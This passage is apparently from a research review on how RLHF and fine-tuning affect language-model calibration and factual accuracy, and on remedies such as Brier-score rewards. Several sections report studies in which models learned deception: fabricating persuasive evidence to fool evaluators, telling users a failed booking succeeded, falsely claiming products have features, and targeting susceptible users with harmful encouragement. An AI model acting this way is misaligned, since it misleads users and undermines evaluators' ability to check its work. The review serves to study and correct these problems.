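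When two copies of the same response differed only in their confidence score, reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence (7 to 10) to the one with low confidence (0 to 3). They did this for good responses, where it is reasonable, but also for bad ones. When the worse of two responses had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they had without the scores. DPO-trained models, whose probabilities imply a score for each response, showed the same bias.

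Leng and colleagues' results don't clearly show that ordinary RLHF makes stated confidence less calibrated, although they write that it does. They compared Llama3-8B after SFT with the same model after PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, on six tests, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence was lower after PPO in nine of the 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B, ECE was higher after PPO in five of the six comparisons without step-by-step reasoning, but never by more than 0.017.

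The change in accuracy helps explain the Llama results. If nearly all of a model's calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 72% to 76% with PPO, while estimated average confidence rose only from 93% to 94%.

In ordinary PPO training, the prompts did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had none to reward. In a further run, Leng and colleagues kept the same reward model but asked for one in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama's average confidence on CommonsenseQA rose to almost 100%, while its accuracy was 77%. Its AUROC fell to 0.51, so its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The bias is therefore most damaging when the responses scored during training include a statement of confidence.

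### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model on copies of each response with high and low confidence scores. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, with high confidence $h$ or low confidence $l$, the training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)\Big]$$

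This pushes the reward model to prefer high confidence after a good response and low confidence after a bad one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare response as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average of recent scores, $\Delta r$. The final reward is

$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\Delta r)(s-0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and the researchers set $w$ to 2. Suppose a response scores one point above average. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward, and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For a response one point below average, the signs are reversed, so the model earns more by admitting doubt.

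The table shows the ECE of Llama3-8B's stated confidence when it answered without reasoning first.

| Test | SFT only | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
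| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Both remedies had lower ECE than ordinary PPO on all six tests, with similar accuracy. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, PPO-M scored 8.05 and PPO-C scored 7.87, close to ordinary PPO's 8.00. A version for DPO also lowered ECE.

The improvement comes mainly from lower confidence overall. Averaged over the six tests, AUROC was about 0.55 after ordinary PPO, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.54 after PPO-C, so the remedies hardly helped distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones. On GSM8K, where the model got about 10% of the answers right without reasoning, its stated confidence was still roughly 90% after PPO-C. Neither method uses correct answers, which makes both easier to apply, but they therefore match confidence to the reward model's scores. A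 persuasive wrong answer that scored above average would still train the model to express high confidence.

### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

Leng and colleagues measured only stated confidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, tests whether a reward for agreement also distorts token confidence. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions, each with a user who proposes a wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 point for disagreeing, and earned 0.2 for any other reply. It could earn up to half a point more for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". The training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. Sahoo also trained a control version on the correct answers to the same questions, using SFT.

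| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| SFT on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the rise from 0.097 to 0.103 about 38% of the time, and Sahoo estimates that reliably detecting an effect this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. "Calibration collapse" in the title refers to what Sahoo thinks such training might cause, not to what happened in this run.

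The weak result is still useful because the reward was so extreme. No company would deliberately reward a model for endorsing false answers, yet 750 steps of this training did not cause a rise close to the average of 0.13 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found between base and post-trained models. It is therefore unsafe to assume that any reward for sycophancy will quickly ruin a model's token confidence.

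The experiment does not show that rewarding approval is harmless either. Sahoo does not report how often the model agreed with wrong answers after training, so it may never have become very sycophantic. In a check before training, it corrected the user in two of three sampled conversations, and if it rarely agreed, reinforcement learning had few agreeable replies to reward. It may also have learned to flatter users in conversation while its probabilities on exam questions stayed the same. The reward included a bonus for words like "certainly", but the test could not detect changes in wording. Sahoo calls the starting model a base model but also describes it as instruction-tuned, so earlier post-training may already have caused some of the damage that the experiment was looking for.

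A larger repetition of Sahoo's experiment would also need a better control. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), rewarding only correctness left small Qwen and Gemma models overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score mostly left them well calibrated. If Sahoo's model had become clearly overconfident, reinforcement learning itself might have been responsible. Comparing it with a model trained by GRPO to give correct answers would separate the effect of Sahoo's reward from that of reinforcement learning itself.

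### Wrong answers that convince people

A model can also become harder to check while its accuracy stays the same. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B to answer two-option questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. They used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They also trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly used simple tests to check programs.

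Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run the code. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in how often evaluators approved | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
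| Passages, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent as much time as before, or slightly more, so carelessness does not explain their errors. After RLHF, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Models trained to be correct misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

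In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reran part of the experiment. Their findings weaken what had looked like strong evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to deceive their raters. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them off after a few hundred. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the passage. The model being trained could seldom find the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it, so almost the only way to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively.

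Chandna and colleagues corrected the version of the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept Llama 3.1 but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy remained close to chance. Access to the whole passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

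This reverses the finding about accuracy, at least in the one case Chandna and colleagues tested. The finding about human evaluators remains open because they did not repeat that part. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive when it is wrong. They also did not retrain the programming model, for which the code cut short about a third of the prompts. Wen and colleagues replied that real raters often lack the time or information to check an answer. This is true of some rating work, but it limits their result to raters who cannot check, which is narrower than their paper's title suggests.

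### Rewarding satisfied customers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models as assistants in a simulated shop. The user wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices, while the assistant had a table of product features. Depending on the trial, the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the table. The study compared models before and after RLHF that aimed for immediate user satisfaction, and used another language model to classify what the assistants said. The figures are for Llama-3-8B.

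| What the table showed | Assistant said the product had the feature, before RLHF | Assistant said so, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Averaged equally across the three situations, the share of the assistant's statements that matched its information fell from 71% before RLHF to 44% after. Factual reliability fell this much even though the prompt contained the correct information whenever it existed.

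Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used its token probabilities to measure whether its beliefs had become less accurate. RLHF greatly increased how often the model asserted claims to which it assigned a low probability. They conclude that the model's claims had mostly stopped reflecting its beliefs, rather than the beliefs becoming less accurate. A test of token confidence could therefore look normal while customers received false information.

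The experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024 and an unusually narrow reward. A company that also collected ratings after customers received their purchases would penalise some of these false claims. But for many questions to a chatbot, nothing later reveals the error, so a user may never learn, for example, that a pleasant answer about history was wrong.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies get such ratings free from their users, and satisfied users are more likely to come back. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the assistant towards responses with good ratings and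 away from those with bad ones.

In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Admitting the error usually earned a bad rating, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In other scenarios, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage drug use when the user wanted encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned them too.

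The ratings in this experiment came from language models instructed to reward bad advice in some situations. Real users might reward it less often, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy scenario with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Two users who described the same problem could receive opposite answers, depending on whether the conversation suggested that they were easily convinced.

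This makes the damage hard to detect from average scores. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. Standard tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Attempts to fix the problem worked only partly. Mixing in conventional safety data improved scores on the sycophancy tests but did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training helped more in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

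### When a language model gives the approval

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters as judges, so a preference for agreement can also come from the instructions they give the judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B. For each value they studied, such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony, they wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasised it and another that suppressed it. They then trained a model for 1,000 steps using each set.

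The models whose judge emphasised these values gave inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than those whose judge suppressed them. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Values chosen at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others, so a developer who asks a judge to reward kindness will not necessarily get a more sycophantic model. The comparison covers only one small model, and the effect is far smaller than the changes in the simulated shop, where models were rewarded for pleasing a customer who could not check the answer.

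## Experiments on fluent and human-like training data

Training data can make a model less accurate even if every statement in it is true. Developers who want fluent, lively or human-sounding answers often take them from people or from a stronger model, and these answers draw on facts that the model in training lacks. The model may learn to write in as much detail without having the facts to do so accurately.

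### Sorting facts by what a model already knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They used short questions about places, people and organisations, such as who founded a company. To measure what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable next token, and 16 randomly sampled answers.

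| Category | Most probable answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with all ten sets | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right with some sets | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the facts in the dataset were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% if training stopped at its best point, where the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy fell to 38.8% if training continued until the model had memorised the whole dataset.

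A simple formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the fractions of the dataset made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the dataset lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that the training data did not include, so learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of companies.

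The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown and the model memorised them. It then got only 55.8% of the highly known test questions right, though it had answered these correctly with every set of examples before fine-tuning. When training stopped early, it got 95.6% right.

Training length matters a great deal here. When training stopped at the best point, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference. Ibrahim and colleagues trained for only two passes over their warm conversations, so their models may have learned few unfamiliar facts.

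As another option, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of the dataset with "I don't know". The trained model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all the test questions, it got about 36% right, down from 43%, but about 22% wrong, down from 57%.

### How unfamiliar examples teach guessing

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. If a model cannot connect a question to its answer, it can still lower its training loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. They call this a "blind guess" and define it as

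$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the target response for example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The same distribution $P$ has to serve for every unfamiliar question. In SFT, the best choice is simply the mix of answers that the unfamiliar examples contain.

To test this, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and arranged the data so that the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model still tended to choose the right letter on familiar test questions. The less familiar a question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C.

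The researchers also trained models on trivia questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions learned to say it when a test question was unfamiliar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were scattered randomly through the training data, the model said it as often about things it knew as about things it didn't. Adding a hedging tone to random answers is therefore unlikely to teach a model when to hedge.

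Suppose a base model has learned only that the fictional Elin Norrby was a Swedish botanist who studied mosses. A human editor who knows more about her writes a livelier, entirely accurate entry: "Elin Norrby fell for mosses at seven, on her grandfather's farm, and had named 14 species by her death in 1961."

Before training, the model mentions a year of death in 10% of such biographies and assigns equal probability to 50 possible years. It therefore gives "1961" a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, which is a loss of 6.2. Training on many biographies like this one can cut the loss to 3.9 just by teaching the model to always state a year, even if it never learns when anyone died. If a user then asks about another obscure botanist, the model will state a wrong year about 98% of the time, compared with about 10% before.

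The editor's biography would pass a fact-check, but training on it could harm one model and not another, depending on what each already knows. The model could also write its own lively version for training, such as "Elin Norrby loved the plants that most of us step on." That would let it practice the tone without practicing inventing dates.

### Better-informed answers and less accurate models

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment much like this example. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once without reference documents and once with them. They then trained copies of the model on each set and measured the share of individual facts in new biographies that were correct.

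| Model | Facts right |
|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1% |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4% |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9% |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% |
| DPO on biographies from memory, preferring the more accurate | 41.6% |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents to those from memory | 23.5% |

The models trained on the more accurate biographies made more factual errors. The two SFT models differ only slightly, and the test covered only 183 people, but the drop to 23.5% is too large to dismiss. DPO trains a model to produce whatever distinguishes the preferred text from the rejected text, and here that was largely detail the model could not have supplied from memory.

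The researchers also trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The share of correct claims in the biographies it wrote fell from 53.1% to 44.7%. The model made more correct claims per biography (21.1, up from 15.3), but its incorrect claims nearly doubled, from 13.5 to 26.8, so about 70% of the additional claims were wrong.

Unfamiliar facts probably explain only part of this decline. When the researchers instead trained the model on its own answers to the same requests, 48.5% of its facts were correct, which reduced the drop from 8.4 percentage points to 4.6. Longer answers may account for some of the remaining drop. The comparison was also uneven because the model without fine-tuning had five sample biographies in its prompt.

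Lin and colleagues propose training on human answers for requests such as stories and on the model's own answers for factual requests. To generate the model's answers, they show the base model five similar requests with human answers and then have it answer the new one. The model can copy the form of the human answers but has to rely on its own knowledge. Training on this mix raised the share of correct facts to 49.5%, and an automated judge rated the answers about as helpful as those of the model trained only on human answers.

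Preference training caused a similar problem. Rewarding only helpfulness made the answers longer and raised errors to 35.0 per biography. Using the remedy in SFT and adding preference pairs based on accuracy raised the share of correct facts from 42.3% to 47.9%, with no loss of helpfulness.

Reward models can also learn from text that exceeds their knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on graded biographies by GPT-3.5 and a second on graded biographies by Llama 2 7B, the model they were training. The first reward model overrated claims about unfamiliar people. After supervised fine-tuning alone, 47% of the facts in the trained model's biographies were true, compared with 53% after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 64% with the second.

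### Imitating ChatGPT's voice

Fluent answers cost less to get from a stronger chatbot than from human writers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

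Tests of knowledge gave a very different result. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers by ChatGPT | 22% | 27% |

The imitators had learned mostly style from the conversations. According to GPT-4, the share of outputs with an authoritative tone rose from 57% in the base model to 98% after training. When ChatGPT used a list, the imitator did too 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. Asked to compare two methods of reinforcement learning, the best imitator wrote an overview, a neat list of differences and a summary, but its account of the methods was completely wrong.

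The table also shows that training on answers from a better-informed model does not always reduce accuracy. ChatGPT, which knew more than LLaMA, also wrote the short factual answers, yet training on them raised accuracy. These answers closely matched the test, and the models made only one pass through the data, which may have been too little to memorise many unfamiliar facts. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses after training on general conversations to distribution shift, the explanation Shi and colleagues later gave for their untouched-data control. The earlier experiment cannot show whether this mismatch or unfamiliar facts caused the losses, because the conversations differed from the short answers in both respects.

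### Human-like language

Human writers also make statements that are true of themselves but false of a language model. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) quote the model Dolly telling a user "i am 30 years old". They measure human-like tone with the GPT-2 method that Ibrahim and colleagues used for warmth, but compare "He said" and "She said" with "It said". In chatbot responses, the human-like tone score correlated strongly with social closeness (0.87) and moderately with warmth (0.45).

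In five human preference datasets, the responses people chose were on average slightly less human-like than the ones they rejected, with a largest gap of about 4%. Replies to greetings were an exception, where people preferred more human-like responses. In a follow-up study, some raters disliked chatbots that claimed to be sorry or to care, while others liked the friendlier tone.

Cheng and colleagues then used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct sound less human, training it on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-like response. The model's score on RewardBench improved, but a control model trained on 500 random preference pairs did about as well. RewardBench is also a poor test of whether tone affects accuracy. In one of its mathematics sets, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model could score better simply by avoiding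 the word.

In *InterviewSim*, a more direct test, training Qwen3-8B to imitate a person led to more factual contradictions than giving it interview examples in the prompt.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Answers that contradict known facts | Personality match | Multiple-choice recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person's name in the prompt | 14.7% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| 100 interview examples in the prompt | 13.8% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
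| Trained on that person's interviews | 16.6% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Trained on 1,000 people's interviews together | 18.2% | 61.4% | 76.3% |

About a third of the gap between 13.8% and 16.6% arose because examples helped the prompted model. Compared with the model given only a name, training added 1.9 points. The trained model was better at picking out facts about the person in a multiple-choice test, so it had not simply forgotten them. It may have learned to answer as interviewees do, with specific names and anecdotes, and made some up when it had none. The researchers did not test this explanation.

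A human-like style can be harmless if only the user's messages have it. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) rewrote users' messages to include the typos, slang and emoji of real people, and had language models write new replies. Models trained on these conversations did about as well on capability benchmarks as models trained on the originals. The replies contained no human author's knowledge, but the language models that wrote them could still have known more than the models being trained.

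### Larger models and self-written answers

A larger model usually knows more, so a given dataset should contain fewer facts that are new to it, but those facts may still do harm. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this mainly in Qwen2.5-1.5B and report that their key findings also held in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The largest model in any of the experiments in this section is Llama 2 70B, from 2023, so the size of the effect in current frontier models is unknown.

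Dang and colleagues made up 3,000 people and trained the model on facts about 2,000 of them, which let them control exactly which facts it had learned. They then fine-tuned it on questions about birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities. When all the birth-year questions in fine-tuning were about people the model had not learned about, its accuracy on the birth years of people it had learned about fell from 55% to 25%. The same small number of new facts of one kind did more damage when fine-tuning included no already learned facts of that kind than when the two were mixed. A style dataset with only a few biographies could therefore do harm if the model has not learned about any of the people in them.

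The damage also spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. If style training gives many answers the same phrasing, it might make this spread easier, though the experiment varied only the wording of questions.

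Adding known facts at the end of training largely reversed the harm. When these facts made up the last 20% of the data, the model did nearly as well on the invented people as one trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in at random helped less.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) rewrites responses in ordinary instruction data to stay within the base model's knowledge, which it tests claim by claim. This reduced false claims and preserved the models' general abilities. The result supports the remedy in *FLAME*, and the method is more selective, since a developer can keep most of a well-written human answer and change only the claims outside the model's knowledge.

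*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) proposes self-distillation, in which a copy of the model saved after the first pass through the data is used as the teacher for the rest of the training. This method does not require sorting the facts beforehand.

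## Tests of training methods meant to restore calibration

Several teams have trained models to report how likely they are to be right, or have recalibrated assistants that were already trained. These methods go further than the fixes described earlier, which were correcting reward models, adapting tone to the request, and presenting an answer as the user's. Most of them greatly improve calibration with little loss of accuracy. The experiments rarely measured style, so it is much less clear whether a chatbot can also keep a pleasant voice.

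### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

A proper scoring rule marks stated probabilities in such a way that honesty earns the best mark on average. The Brier score is one example. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add it to the usual reward for a right answer:

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence scores −0.01.

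If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence $q$ is $2(p-q)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, so the expected reward rises until $q=p$ and then falls. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 95% earns about 0.43. At $q=p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

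The reward needs both a correctness term and a Brier term. When Damani and colleagues used only the Brier term, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which were always wrong but perfectly calibrated. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can cause the same failure even when combined with a reward for correctness. Under that combination, an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns less than a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence. A model trained this way gave an invalid answer almost every time in a guessing game with five options, but it behaved normally on ordinary questions.

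In the main experiment, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
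| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and not at all on the other tests. It also raised AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.50 to 0.69, which means the model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The corrected reward models hardly achieved this. The method also improved calibration in a finished assistant, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, where ECE was 0.09 with the method and 0.38 without it. The gain was smaller in Qwen3-8B, with an ECE of 0.23 compared with 0.36.

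The model may have had most of the information it needed before training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model's internal activity before and after similar training and concluded that the pretrained model already had a signal of likely error. Training mainly improved how the model turned that signal into a stated confidence.

The main practical drawback is longer responses. The model analyzed its own uncertainty in writing before stating a number, which raised the average response length from 92 to 249 tokens. Without the analysis, responses averaged 113 tokens and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09, still far below 0.37.

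All these tests used short answers that a program or another model could check, and none measured tone. The confidence appears as a number in a separate field after the answer, so the method might preserve a pleasant voice, but it might equally leave an assertive answer sounding just as certain to anyone who doesn't look at the number.

### Overconfidence without any reward for style

In the table above, rewarding only correct answers left accuracy on the six other tests almost unchanged but raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. After training, the model's confidence ratings were between 85% and 100% for nearly every answer. Overconfidence can therefore arise without any reward for tone, as the theory of reward training predicts.

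Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report the same problem in Qwen3-8B. While they trained the model on mathematics with a reward only for correctness, its average token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 across five mathematics tests.

Their other figures are less clear-cut. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE of token confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248. When they asked the model to state its confidence, overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. Under the paper's formula, overconfidence could never exceed ECE, but here it does. The figure presumably averages only over groups of answers where confidence was too high, so it can rise even while such answers become rarer. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that correctness training can make a model's remaining overconfidence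 more severe.

Ma and colleagues also argue that a shared reward for accuracy and calibration puts the two goals in conflict. If a model's confident answers are more often right, a training step that makes right answers more likely also raises its average confidence, which is the wrong direction for an overconfident model. This is consistent with the calculation by Damani and colleagues, which describes the best possible policy, because the conflict arises while the model is still being trained toward it.

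The proposed solution, DCPO, gives the two parts of a response separate rewards. The tokens of the reasoning and answer earn a reward only for correctness, and the tokens that state confidence earn

$$-\big|q-\big(\lambda \bar c+(1-\lambda)c\big)\big|$$

where $\bar c$ is the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The group average matters because an absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. If $c$ were the only target, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn most at a stated confidence of 100%.

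| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on five mathematics tests | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Brier term in a shared reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards (DCPO) | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The shared reward lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points on average compared with correctness-only training, but the loss was concentrated in the hardest tests. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, and rose slightly on the three easier tests. The shared reward also lowered accuracy by about five points on a set of programming problems. Separate rewards avoided nearly all of these losses. Asking for a confidence statement may itself lower accuracy, since the correctness-only model scored 60.4% when the researchers measured its token probabilities instead.

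The experiments covered only mathematics and code and did not measure style. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to limit the loss of accuracy in another way, by also using the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### Training the wording by its use to a reader

A number in a separate field is of little use in a paragraph that makes ten claims. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore judge a text by what a reader can predict after reading it. Suppose a model writes a paragraph $z$, and a reader then answers a related question $x$ by giving a probability to each possible answer. If $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability the reader gives to the true answer $y$, the model earns

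$$R=\log f(x,z)_y$$

A paragraph that leads the reader to assign 70% probability to the true answer scores −0.36, and one that leads the reader to assign it 10% scores −2.30. This score is also logarithmic, but a deliberately wrong answer doesn't help the model, because the model is rewarded for moving the reader towards the truth, not for correctly predicting its own failure.

In the first stage of training, the researchers had Llama 2 7B write several paragraphs on each topic, and another language model merged them into one summary. The summary stated claims confidently if they appeared in most of the paragraphs and doubtfully if they were rare. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama 2 7B to express doubt in prose. The second stage was reinforcement learning with the reward above. Small language models took the reader's place because asking people to read every paragraph would have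 been far too slow.

For the final test, human readers answered trivia questions from the paragraphs alone, ignoring anything they already knew.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Readers' accuracy | ECE of readers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for factual accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Fine-tuning on the merged summaries | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the reader | 60.1% | 0.116 |

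In the first row, accuracy and ECE add up to 100%, so the readers must have treated nearly every answer as certain. The full method removed most of that false certainty without lowering accuracy. Simply asking GPT-4 to mark its doubts with probabilities achieved much less, lowering ECE only from 0.220 to 0.212 with a language model as the reader.

The method also helped on biographies, which the training had not included. Of the individual claims checked, 46.8% were correct, compared with 39.9% for the model trained for accuracy, and ECE fell from 0.601 to 0.266. Band and colleagues attribute part of the higher accuracy to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. On biomedical questions, ECE was still 0.342.

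Training models to state their confidence in the text itself is the most relevant of the three kinds of remedy to what chatbot users read, but it restores calibration by changing the style. In Band and colleagues' work, a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne contains phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence" and "I also think with 50% likelihood". The main results cover what readers learned, but not whether they enjoyed the text. Percentages are easy to interpret, and Band and colleagues leave open how well people and models agree on the meaning of vaguer phrases. A friendly chatbot would probably rely on vaguer phrases, such as "I have a feeling it's Canberra, but do check", so calibration in that style needs a separate test.

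### Repairing a finished assistant

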